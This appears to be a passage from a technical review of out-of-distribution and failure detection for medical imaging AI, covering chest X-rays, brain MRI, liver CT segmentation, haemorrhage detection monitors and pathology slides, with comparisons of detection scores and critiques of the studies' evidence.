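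The 0.999 average depends partly on the choice of outliers. Half of the 3,088 added images were X-rays from one of the three test collections, though not the images used in the test. With only everyday photographs as outliers, the average fell to 0.913. Li, Lu and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy on small photographs. Here, adding 3,088 outliers did not clearly have that effect, but with more than 200,000, the classifier's mean AUROC for chest findings dropped by up to three percentage points.

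A side view of the chest is closer to the training data. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained an image generator on frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection. For each new X-ray, their method searches for the most similar image the generator can produce, runs a statistical test on the difference between the two, and flags the X-ray if the p-value is below 0.05.

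The method separated side views from frontal ones with 97.5% accuracy at the best of five settings and 82.5% at the worst, so a hospital that had to choose the setting beforehand should expect less than 97.5%. When side views were the familiar class instead, accuracy ranged from 78% to 92.5%. In the abstract, Karimi and colleagues claim accuracy above 92.5% across thresholds, which does not match their results. They do not give the size of the test set.

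An ordinary classifier can also detect side views. Zech and colleagues needed to remove them from their data, so they labelled a few hundred X-rays by hand and trained a network for each of two hospitals on about 200 of them. The networks sorted 187 of 190 and 102 of 102 test images correctly. A hospital that knows which mistake to expect can train a classifier to catch it, so a general OOD detector is useful mainly for unexpected changes.

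### Pacemakers, sex and unseen diseases

Detection gets much harder when the image is a proper frontal chest X-ray and only the finding it shows is new. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on ten findings from the NIH collection and held back four others (enlarged heart, nodule, mass and collapsed lung). They tuned each detector on one of the four and tested it on the other three. No method was significantly more accurate than chance, though many of the same methods had performed adequately on photographs and on X-rays of other body parts.

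Berger, Paschali and colleagues (*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021) ran the same detectors on the standard laboratory test and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Anthony and Kamnitsas (*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, 2023) later used CheXpert to test two other changes. They searched half of its frontal X-rays by hand for pacemakers, trained models on patients without any medical device, and tested whether detectors flagged the X-rays with pacemakers. They also trained models on men only and tested them on women.

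Both studies included ODIN, a variant of the softmax score. It first alters each image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, on the assumption that confidence rises more for familiar images. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | House numbers | 0.939 | 0.984 | 0.964 | Berger and colleagues |
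| Enlarged heart, collapsed lung | Fractures | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.841 | Berger and colleagues |
| Lung opacity, pleural effusion | Fractures, pneumonia | 0.458 | 0.526 | 0.862 | Berger and colleagues |
| No medical device | Pacemakers | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.661 | Anthony and Kamnitsas |
| Men | Women | 0.570 | 0.556 | 0.604 | Anthony and Kamnitsas |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the three in the laboratory test but close to guessing on every chest X-ray task. These results and its 0.982 on hands and arms fit the pattern that Hong and colleagues found across earlier medical studies. Berger and colleagues suspected that the problem was too many features, but reducing the number did not help. When they plotted the features, the fractures largely overlapped the two known conditions.

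ODIN seems to be the exception, and Berger and colleagues recommended it as consistently useful. The pacemaker result weakens that advice, because ODIN scored only 0.661 there even though Anthony and Kamnitsas had tuned it on OOD images. ODIN also alters the images in a way that pushes the classifier's confidence close to its maximum for all of them, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images differ very little and a usable threshold is hard to set. Berger and colleagues spread the scores out again by rescaling the logits, which left the AUROC unchanged.

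Anthony and Kamnitsas traced much of the Mahalanobis score's failure to where in the network people measure it, which is usually the last layer before the output. When they measured the distance at every step of the network, the best step gave an AUROC of 0.751 for pacemakers, and a different step gave 0.722 for women. Those figures are too optimistic because finding the best step required seeing the results. Adding up the distances from all the layers except the last avoids this problem and gave 0.714 and 0.703. That is a real improvement for very little work, but 0.714 is still weak for detecting pacemakers, which any radiologist would see at once.

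A newer method, *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025), does better on pacemakers but needs more computation, because it trains a new network for every incoming X-ray to tell that X-ray apart from the training images. If the network learns to do this quickly, the X-ray is probably unusual. The training images can stay with the developer, because the hospital and the developer exchange only the network's parameters.

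On 1,000 ordinary X-rays and 1,000 with pacemakers, this method reached an AUROC of 0.839, against 0.777 for the best of seven other methods. The FPR95 was 61%, which is uncomfortably high for clinical use whichever class counts as positive. Each image takes between 40 seconds and four minutes, depending on the dataset. At Phu Tho's rate of roughly 100 chest X-rays a day, the method would need one to seven hours of computing daily, which a hospital could manage if the results weren't urgent.

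### Frontal X-rays from another hospital

In all the CheXpert tests, the familiar and unfamiliar images came from the same hospital. Cao and colleagues accidentally came closer to testing a change of hospital. For their NIH model, the "incorrectly prepared" images were side views, children's X-rays and two kinds of front-to-back X-ray, all from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They tuned the detectors on one of these four groups and tested them on the other three. A detector could therefore have done well by learning to recognise PadChest images, regardless of the view.

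Another of their experiments helps to separate the two explanations by keeping the hospital the same. The familiar images were PadChest side views, and the unfamiliar ones were other views from PadChest. Many methods still did adequately, which suggests that a change of view is enough for detection. The experiment doesn't show how much the change of hospital added in the NIH test, or whether it would have been enough without a change of view.

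*AdverX-Ray* (2025) presents a detector that learns from small patches of X-rays and aims to separate images taken on other machines from images taken on the familiar machine at different settings. This distinction is the right one because hospitals change settings all the time and don't want an alarm each time. Karimi and colleagues write that the method struggles with devices it hasn't seen. Their remark is weak evidence because they were promoting a rival method, but it matters because a newly installed scanner would be an unseen device.

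*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several networks on each of four collections (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, NIH and PadChest) and tested them on the others. Performance fell consistently, and measures that depend on finding the positive cases fell more than AUROC. For models trained on PadChest and tested on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, the area under the precision–recall curve fell by more than 0.5 with every type of network.

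*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that one network trained on NIH images had an average AUROC of 0.857 on NIH images and 0.824 on CheXpert, a modest loss. But with the thresholds chosen at NIH, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that it caught fell from 42% to under 1%, and the share of enlarged hearts fell from 41% to 14%. The network still ranked patients well for both findings, with AUROCs above 0.82, but the thresholds were in the wrong place for CheXpert. For some other findings, the share of cases it caught rose.

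These results suggest that rejecting images is the wrong response to a change of hospital. A detector that perfectly identified images from a new hospital would reject every CheXpert image, even though the classifier's ranking of them still worked. Resetting the classifier's thresholds on a sample of local X-rays that a radiologist has read should recover much of the lost sensitivity without an OOD detector.

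Staff also usually know when they install a model in a new hospital or buy a new scanner. A per-image detector is more useful when the change is hidden, for example when X-rays arrive from a referring clinic or a software update changes how images are processed. The tags stored with each image might reveal some of these changes, but Nguyen and colleagues found that tag values are not standardised and often depend on local habits.

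### Separating the scanner from the patients

A good AUROC on another hospital's X-rays doesn't prove that a detector responded to the change of scanner, because hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, how old they are and who labels the images. In an extreme example from Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. On the combined sets, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. That was higher than either hospital's own model achieved on its own X-rays.

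The same confusion can flatter an OOD detector. Consider a score that responds only to consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, and is blind to everything about the scanner. Radiologists' reports put consolidation in 59.7% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 4.2% of the NIH ones. If the score is 1 when consolidation is present and 0 otherwise, its AUROC for telling the two hospitals apart is

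$$0.5+\frac{0.597-0.042}{2}\approx 0.78$$

That is well above what most methods achieved on pacemakers, even though the score has detected no change of equipment. A score that measured only age would do nearly as well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 if ages follow a normal distribution. The Mount Sinai patients were on average 63 years old and the NIH patients 47, with a standard deviation of about 16.5 years in each group.

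Datasets also differ in how their images were labelled, which affects whether a flagged image counts as a model error. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, while two different programs extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from written reports. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* found that its network's average AUROC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 on VinDr-CXR, the public part of the Vietnamese dataset behind the Phu Tho system. This was probably because several radiologists had agreed on the Vietnamese labels, so fewer of the network's correct answers were counted as errors.

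Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of one difference between hospitals, the pneumonia rate. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and set the rates themselves. With the same rate at both, a model trained on the mixture did about as well in Indiana as on its own test patients. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital, the model used the hospital as a clue to the disease, which improved its results on its own test patients but not in Indiana.

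Detector studies could use this design by matching images from the two hospitals on disease, age, sex and view before comparing scores. Any remaining difference in scores would be better evidence that the detector responds to the equipment. The best-controlled comparison would X-ray the same patients on both machines on the same day, but that would give them a second dose of radiation for no medical benefit.

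## Scans that a medical model gets wrong

Most of the chest X-ray tests measured whether a detector could recognise an unfamiliar image. Hospitals have more use for a detector that finds the scans their model gets wrong, and a few groups have tested this directly on CT and MRI scans. The most realistic of these tests gave encouraging results, but it included only 18 model errors.

### Surgical video and brain MRI

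In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detection methods on 14 medical datasets. All 24 work on an existing classifier without retraining it. The team trained one classifier to name the instrument in videos of gallbladder operations and another to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on brain MRI. A third classifier sorted cells on tissue slides.

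They tested each classifier on three kinds of unfamiliar image. For the surgical videos, the covariate shift was smoke from burnt tissue in front of the familiar instruments. The near-OOD frames came from other operations with other instruments, including robotic surgery on pigs, and the far-OOD images showed bowel polyps and cataract surgery. For MRI, the covariate shift was either a different type of MRI image or a scanner that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The near-OOD scans showed strokes, large tumours, or the same people in a CT scanner, and the far-OOD scans showed hearts and abdomens. The AUROCs for five of the scores were:

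| Score | Video: smoke | Video: near-OOD | Video: far-OOD | MRI: covariate shift | MRI: near-OOD | MRI: far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.320 | 0.502 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.535 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.320 | 0.402 | 0.343 | 0.339 | 0.494 | 0.697 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.341 | 0.554 | 0.378 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.560 | 0.765 | 0.515 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
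| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.651 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Many of these values are below 0.5, which means that the score ranks unfamiliar images as *more* normal than familiar ones. In the pig operations, for example, the classifier's average confidence was 79% when it called a familiar instrument a "grasper", but 94% when it called one of the unfamiliar robotic instruments a grasper. It seems to have used "grasper" for instruments that didn't clearly belong to any other class.

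The classifier was more confident that the polyp images contained no instrument than it was in its predictions on familiar images, so the softmax score failed to flag them. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so the confident answer was nearly always right, but the benchmark still counts it as a missed detection.

Scores based on features did best on medical images, while scores based on the classifier's outputs did better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The feature-based scores had an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.92 on MRI and 0.71 on the videos, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 for the output-based scores. ViM, which combines features and logits, came closest to working on both kinds of image, averaging 0.81 on the medical sets and 0.72 on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that medical images vary less in brightness and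 have fewer classes, which may leave the features of familiar images in tighter clusters.

The all-layer Mahalanobis score looks close to solving the problem, partly because of how the researchers weighted the layers. They fit a small model on familiar and unfamiliar examples, and the unfamiliar ones came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. The score also depends heavily on covariate shift, and it did much worse on tissue slides when only the type of cancer changed. Another weakness of the video results is that all 427 familiar test frames came from a single operation.

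Gutbrod and colleagues deliberately keep detection separate from the classifier's accuracy, so their results are good evidence about novelty and weak evidence about errors.

### Children and patients from sub-Saharan Africa

The brain scans above differ from the training data in the disease, the scanner or the type of image, but the patients can differ too. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to grade brain tumours on MRI scans of adults. They tested whether a detector would flag tumour scans from children and from patients in sub-Saharan Africa.

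Their detector is a normalizing flow, a network that can run in both directions. It stretches and bends the cloud of training features until the cloud has the shape of a standard normal distribution, for which the density has a simple formula. If $f$ is the flow, $x$ the feature vector of a scan and $p_Z$ the normal density, then

$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

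The last term corrects for how much the flow stretches the space around $x$. A scan with a low density $p_X(x)$ counts as unusual. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, the flow doesn't rely on the original features forming Gaussian clouds.

The detector was perfect on easy cases and poor on subtle ones:

| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 1.000 |
| CT of the head | 0.991 |
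| Children with brain tumours | 0.805 |
| Adults after epilepsy surgery | 0.672 |
| Healthy adults | 0.627 |
| Artificially reduced resolution | 0.616 |
| Brain tumour patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.601 |
| Stroke patients | 0.590 |

To catch 95% of the children's scans, a hospital would also have to flag 111 of the 155 familiar test scans. To catch 95% of the African scans, it would have to flag 132 of the familiar ones, and no hospital would run a detector with so many false alarms.

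The African scans differed in image quality as well as in the patients' ages and how the disease presented. The weak result for reduced resolution may partly explain the result for these scans. The software shrinks each scan from 240 × 240 × 155 points to 112 × 112 × 112 before the network processes it, which removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes a sharp scan from a blurred one.

It is unclear whether a hospital should want these scans flagged. The same tumour grades apply to African patients, so this is a covariate shift, and the detection scores don't show whether the classifier graded their tumours less accurately.

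Lotfi and colleagues also ran a test that complicates the ranking in OpenMIBOOD. On tiny CT slices, with X-rays, skin photographs and other medical images as the unfamiliar set, softmax had an AUROC of 0.855 and Mahalanobis 0.647. On the brain scans the order reversed, with softmax at 0.466 and Mahalanobis at 0.809. Feature scores are therefore not always better on medical images. The flow had the highest AUROC in both tests, 0.938 and 0.846, but its inventors ran the comparison.

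### A brightness histogram does better than neural networks

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which give one answer per image, a segmentation model labels every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to outline an organ or tumour. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) trained one such model to outline lung nodules on chest CT and another to outline a benign tumour of the hearing nerve on brain MRI.

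Researchers built 13 tests from public data. Seven used real scans that differed from the familiar ones, such as scans from other scanners, scans of COVID-19 patients or healthy brains, and CT scans of the liver and head. For the other six, the researchers used software to damage familiar scans, for example by adding noise or traces of patient movement.

Here FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar scans that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so random guessing would give 0.95. Methods not built for segmentation had mean FPR95s between 0.59 and 0.84. They included softmax entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities) and disagreement within an ensemble of five networks. Two methods designed for 3D scans reached 0.38 and 0.31.

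The researchers then tried a much cruder method. They counted how many voxels of a scan fell into each range of brightness, compressed this histogram into fewer numbers, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the training scans' histograms. The method took almost no computing and had a mean FPR95 of 0.25. In several tests its FPR95 was 0, so it flagged every unfamiliar scan while accepting 95% of the familiar ones.

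A histogram contains no information about shape, since shuffling all the voxels of a scan would leave it unchanged. The histogram detector's success suggests that many of the test scans differed from the training scans in overall brightness, which a change of scanner or body part easily produces. A model that outlines tumours may still work well on such scans. It could also fail on a scan with ordinary brightness and a strangely shaped tumour, which this detector could miss.

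Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in a follow-up paper, *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, by proposing a measure called Expected Performance Drop. It weights each scan by how much worse the segmentation gets, so missing a scan has little effect on the result if the model outlined it well. It also removes the need to decide which scans count as OOD. However, calculating it requires correct outlines for comparison, which hospitals rarely have for new patients.

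### Liver outlines at MD Anderson

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, a June 2026 preprint by Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, studies a model already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The model outlines the liver on CT scans, which helps doctors measure the liver's volume and plan surgery. It is an nnU-Net, a segmentation network that derives most of its settings from the training data. Its developers trained it on 2,840 scans. For the study, experts judged the model's outlines.

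The researchers took one routine scan from each of 400 MD Anderson patients and from each of 100 patients in an external database, which covered 69 sites in seven countries. Two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher in interventional radiology rated each of the model's liver outlines from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if most of the raters gave it 3 or less, meaning that somebody would have to correct at least 10% of the liver slices before clinical use. The model failed on 13 of the MD Anderson scans and 5 of the external ones.

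Each score also needed a threshold. The researchers set these on a further 400 patients, among whom one of the radiologists had found 52 failures. For each score they chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J, the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines flagged. The test results were as follows, with the counts worked out from the reported rates:

| Score | Internal AUROC | Failures caught, of 13 | False alarms, of 387 | External AUROC | Failures caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 95 |
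|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.64 | 7 | 77 | 0.60 | 2 | 46 |
| Softmax, rescaled logits | 0.56 | 2 | 14 | 0.47 | 1 | 16 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 4 | 58 | 0.37 | 0 | 38 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.78 | 10 | 143 | 0.97 | 5 | 44 |
| Pairwise DSC | 0.91 | 11 | 89 | 1.00 | 5 | 23 |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 0.97 | 13 | 46 | 1.00 | 5 | 22 |

The last two scores compare whole outlines. This nnU-Net consists of five networks, each trained on a different four-fifths of the training scans. All five outline the liver, which gives ten pairs of outlines. For two outlined volumes $A$ and $B$, the Dice similarity coefficient (DSC) measures the overlap:

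$$\mathrm{DSC}(A,B)=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Pairwise DSC is the average over the ten pairs. Bennett and colleagues' own version, Pairwise Surface DSC, compares only the surfaces $\partial A$ and $\partial B$. It counts the points on each surface that lie within 2 mm of the other one:

$$\mathrm{SDSC}(A,B)=\frac{|\{a\in\partial A: d(a,\partial B)\le 2\}|+|\{b\in\partial B: d(b,\partial A)\le 2\}|}{|\partial A|+|\partial B|}$$

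Both scores are subtracted from 1, so that high values point to a failure.

The surface score is more informative than the DSC. For example, if one network outlines a liver of 1,500 ml and another leaves out 30 ml at the tip of the left lobe, the DSC is still $2\times 1{,}470/2{,}970=0.99$. If the missing tip makes up 5% of the surface, the surface score is about 0.95. The threshold was very strict, flagging a scan when, on average, more than 0.33% of the surface points were over 2 mm from the other outline.

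In the internal test, Pairwise Surface DSC correctly flagged 13 failures and raised about 46 false alarms, a precision of 22%. In the external test the precision was about 19%. Because failures were rare, this precision is still useful. A technician could find all 13 internal failures by checking 59 outlines instead of 400, while 59 outlines picked at random would include about two. The score also adds little computation here because this nnU-Net runs all five networks anyway. A hospital whose model consists of one network would have to train and run more.

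### How far to trust the liver result

The perfect detection rate is based on only 18 failures, so it is much less certain than its reported 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 suggests. Bennett and colleagues computed that interval by resampling their own cases, which included no missed failures, so no resample could include one. If the true detection rate is $p$, the chance of catching all 18 failures is $p^{18}$, which is 2.5% at $p=0.81$. The data are therefore compatible with a score that misses nearly one failure in five.

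The team that ran the comparison also invented the winning method. It caught a larger share of failures than ordinary ensemble disagreement and Pairwise DSC, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did raise fewer false alarms. On the 400 patients used for setting thresholds, who had nearly three times as many failures as the two test sets combined, ensemble disagreement and Pairwise Surface DSC had the same Youden's J, 0.64, compared with 0.27 for the softmax score and 0.14 for energy. The evidence that ensemble methods outperform softmax and energy is therefore stronger than the evidence that this ensemble method outperforms the others.

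Oddly, Pairwise Surface DSC did better in the internal test, with a J of 0.88, than on the patients used to choose its threshold, possibly because of how the scans were labelled. The radiologist who labelled the threshold set was stricter than the other readers and would have failed about 10% of the internal test outlines, while the majority vote failed 3%. The internal test counted only the failures that at least two readers agreed on, which are probably more obvious and so easier to detect. A hospital with stricter standards is likely to have a lower detection rate.

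Most failures came from unusual anatomy. The most common failure was an outline that cut off part of the left lobe of an enlarged liver. The model also failed on patients with many cysts or metastases, a distended stomach, or a portal vein that doctors had partly blocked before surgery. The change of hospital mattered little. The external scans came from 31 scanner models, but their average rating was 4.49, compared with 4.47 for the internal scans. A detector that perfectly identified scans from outside hospitals would have flagged all 100 external scans, though the model failed on only five of them. It would also have missed every internal failure except possibly one, because one external scan had been included in the internal set by mistake.

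The study excluded incomplete and unreadable scans, so it doesn't show how the score would respond to an input that should never have reached the model. The threshold may also need resetting after every update, which would first require finding new failures to set it on. With a failure rate of 3%, a radiologist would have to check about 1,700 outlines to collect another 52 failures.

### Why softmax did so badly on livers

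When Bennett and colleagues coloured each voxel of one scan with extensive metastases by its softmax uncertainty, the part of the liver that the model had missed stood out. This information can get lost when software turns millions of voxel values into one number. Suppose the model is 99% confident everywhere except in a missed region that makes up 1% of the scan, where it is 60% confident. Its average confidence falls only from 0.990 to 0.986. A slightly blurred edge around a good outline could lower the average just as much.

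Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that this step, called aggregation, has had too little attention. They say researchers usually study either uncertainty at each pixel or failure of the whole image, and rarely how to get from one to the other. Their benchmark compares both kinds of method, and Bennett and colleagues took Pairwise DSC from it. The ensemble that did poorly in Vasiliuk and colleagues' tests averaged its disagreement over all the voxels of a scan, which dilutes disagreement confined to a small area. Comparing outlines avoids most of this dilution because it leaves out the vast majority of voxels, which are far from the liver.

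Softmax does better when a model gives a single diagnosis. Bernhardt and colleagues found that no advanced score consistently beat it at finding misclassified images, but they tested only familiar kinds of image. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger added distribution shifts in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023). One of their four tasks was to classify lung nodules on CT slices as benign or malignant. They damaged some images with software and, in separate experiments, left certain kinds of nodule out of training, such as those with a spiky surface.

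They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). It ranks $n$ images from most to least confident and averages the error rate over every possible cut-off:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the }k\text{ most confident}}{k}$$

A lower AURC is better. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of images, a random confidence score gives an AURC of about 10%, and a score that ranks every error last gives about 0.5%. Unlike AUROC, AURC also gets worse when the classifier makes more errors.

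For lung nodules, softmax had an AURC of 6.7% on familiar images, 8.2% on damaged ones and 12.1% on unseen kinds of nodule. The best overall method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. It reduced these figures slightly, to 5.8%, 7.1% and 11.5%. A method designed for OOD detection did better than softmax on familiar nodules (5.0%) but far worse on unseen kinds (20.2%). That method also changes how the classifier learns, so part of the difference may come from worse diagnoses.

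No confidence score in the study reliably prevented silent failures. Some errors occurred because a malignant nodule looked like a typical benign one. A confidence score based on the same features is unlikely to catch those errors.

These findings are consistent with the liver result. Two networks that classify a nodule can differ only in one label and its probability, while two outlines of a liver can differ at thousands of points, so there is much more to compare across an ensemble. The method may not work on other structures, and Bennett and colleagues say it still needs testing on small or complicated ones such as tumours.

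### Lung tumours that aren't there

In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) studied how to detect unfamiliar scans given to a model that outlines lung cancers on CT. They tested it on 140 scans of lung cancer patients and 1,916 scans from other datasets. The near-OOD scans showed chests with a blood clot in the lung, or came from patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. The far-OOD scans showed kidney cancers or a healthy pancreas. The model marked at least one "tumour" on almost 90% of the unfamiliar scans.

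Their detector, RF-Deep, cuts out several regions around each supposed tumour and takes the segmentation network's features from them. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then decides whether the scan is unfamiliar. They train the forest on examples of both kinds, a form of outlier exposure. The AUROCs were:

| Score | Blood clots | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
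|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.886 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Energy | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| RF-Deep | 0.958 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In each of these tests, RF-Deep had been trained on other scans from the same dataset. When the researchers left the tested dataset out of the training, its AUROC fell to 0.912 for blood clots and 0.910 for the COVID-negative patients. At the threshold that accepts 95% of lung cancer scans, it then accepted 26% of the blood clot scans and 43% of the COVID-negative scans. These figures are more relevant to unexpected kinds of scans, and they show only a small advantage over the energy score.

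Softmax looks far better here than on livers, partly because Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan averaged it over the predicted tumour only. They also scored detectors on whether a scan came from an unfamiliar dataset, not on whether the model had made a mistake. On roughly a tenth of the unfamiliar scans the model marked no tumour, which is correct for a patient without lung cancer, yet a detector gains points for flagging them. A badly drawn outline of a real lung cancer counts as familiar, so a detector loses points for flagging it. The labels make sense for the rest of the unfamiliar scans, since a lung tumour marked in a healthy abdomen is plainly an error.

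### Five networks checking a haemorrhage detector

Most of the scores described so far need the model's features, its probabilities or the outlines from its separate networks. Commercial software usually gives a hospital only the final answer. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for that situation. They trained five networks of their own to detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT and counted how many agreed with a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

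On 2,919 scans, the results were:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When any disagreement counted as a flag, the monitor caught 454 of the 592 errors (77%), and 35% of the scans it flagged were errors. The software was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it, compared with 20% of scans overall. That is useful, but well short of the perfect detection in the liver study, which was based on 18 errors.

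A method based on agreement can't catch an error that every network makes, as happened with these 138 scans. Most of them had extremely faint bleeding or something that closely resembled blood, and the five networks made the same mistake despite being trained independently. Fang and colleagues class 117 of the 138 as negative. Their accuracy figures for negative answers fit the counts only if "negative" refers to the software's answer, so the software and all five networks appear to have missed a haemorrhage in 117 patients. Any two of the five liver networks share three-quarters of their training scans, so these networks have more in common and could well make shared errors that 18 failures were too few to reveal.

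Flagging every disagreement would have put a warning on 45% of scans, so Fang and colleagues chose stricter rules. A "haemorrhage" answer got a warning if at most two of the five networks agreed with it, and a "no haemorrhage" answer only if none did. The researchers then estimated the benefit at different rates of haemorrhage, assuming that radiologists would correct every flagged error.

When the software answered "haemorrhage", the warnings were worthwhile at every haemorrhage rate. At 5%, the rate among the hospital's outpatients, they raised the accuracy of these answers by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of cases. When the software answered "no haemorrhage", the benefit depended on the rate. At 30%, typical of the emergency department, accuracy rose by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of cases. At 5%, these answers were already 98% accurate, and the warnings raised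 accuracy by 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4% of cases. The same monitor with the same settings could therefore be useful in the emergency department but mostly a nuisance in the outpatient clinic.

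## Unseen tissue, rare tumours and staining in pathology slides

To make a pathology slide, a laboratory cuts a piece of tissue into thin sections and stains them, usually with two dyes that colour cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner records the slide at such high magnification that a neural network can't process the whole image at once. Software therefore cuts the image into hundreds to tens of thousands of square patches. The network processes each patch separately, and a further step combines the results into one answer. An OOD detector also scores each patch separately but has to make one decision about the whole slide.

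Familiar and unfamiliar tissue often appear on the same slide. A lymph node with a rare tumour may also contain plenty of ordinary lymph tissue, and a prostate biopsy may include a fold, a blurred strip or a scrap of foreign tissue. In *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 27 prostate slides with such artefacts, which covered at most 17.5% of any slide.

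### Combining the patch scores

The usual choices, according to Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, are to average the patch scores or to take the highest one:

$$S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad S_{\text{max}}=\max_i s_i$$

A slide's highest patch score is better for detecting a small fragment of foreign tissue, while the average is better for detecting a slight change across the whole slide. Suppose a slide has 5,000 patches, and the scores of familiar patches are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 50 patches contain foreign tissue and score 3 points higher, the slide's average rises by only 0.03, about two standard errors, but the highest score rises from about 3.7 to 5.3, which is easy to detect. If instead every patch scores 0.3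 higher, the average rises by 21 standard errors, while the highest score rises only to 4.0, well within its normal variation. The average is even worse at finding small fragments in practice, because staining makes it vary slightly between real slides.

The maximum has its own weakness because it rises with the number of patches. When Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues trained a model on lymph nodes and tested it on prostate biopsies, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.992 and the maximum gave 0.457, slightly worse than guessing. When they swapped the tissues, both methods reached at least 0.999. The likely reason is that lymph node slides are larger, so they have more patches and more chances of a high score. This would have made the familiar lymph nodes look unfamiliar in the first test and the unfamiliar ones easier to detect in the second.

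*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system for classifying lung cancers. One of its scores is close to the opposite of the maximum, since it uses only the 20 patches the network is least uncertain about. A slide then counts as unusual only if even its most familiar patches look strange. That makes sense for a slide with no recognisable tumour, but the score would miss a foreign fragment beside an ordinary tumour.

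### Changes of stain, scanner and hospital

The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* lists staining, tissue fixation, section thickness and scanners among the things that differ between laboratories. These differences are covariate shifts, which a good model should tolerate, unlike tissue for which it has no label. According to the review, a model may learn these technical features instead of the disease, especially when they correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. Chest X-ray models did this when pneumonia was much more common at one hospital.

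Studies disagree on how much a change of hospital harms performance. In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* (2020), Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues trained networks on slides from six hospitals to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. An ordinary network classified 90.5% of patches correctly on new slides from two of the training hospitals and 94.3% on slides from a hospital outside the training data.

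*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports that two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 on validation images fell to 0.58 and 0.50 on 1,264 images from other institutions, and classified most normal tissue as malignant. Besides differences in staining and scanners, the new images had a higher magnification and came from a different population. The training data may also explain part of the contrast with Thagaard and colleagues' result. The oral cancer models were trained on one archive that software had altered to imitate five centres, rather than on slides prepared at several hospitals.

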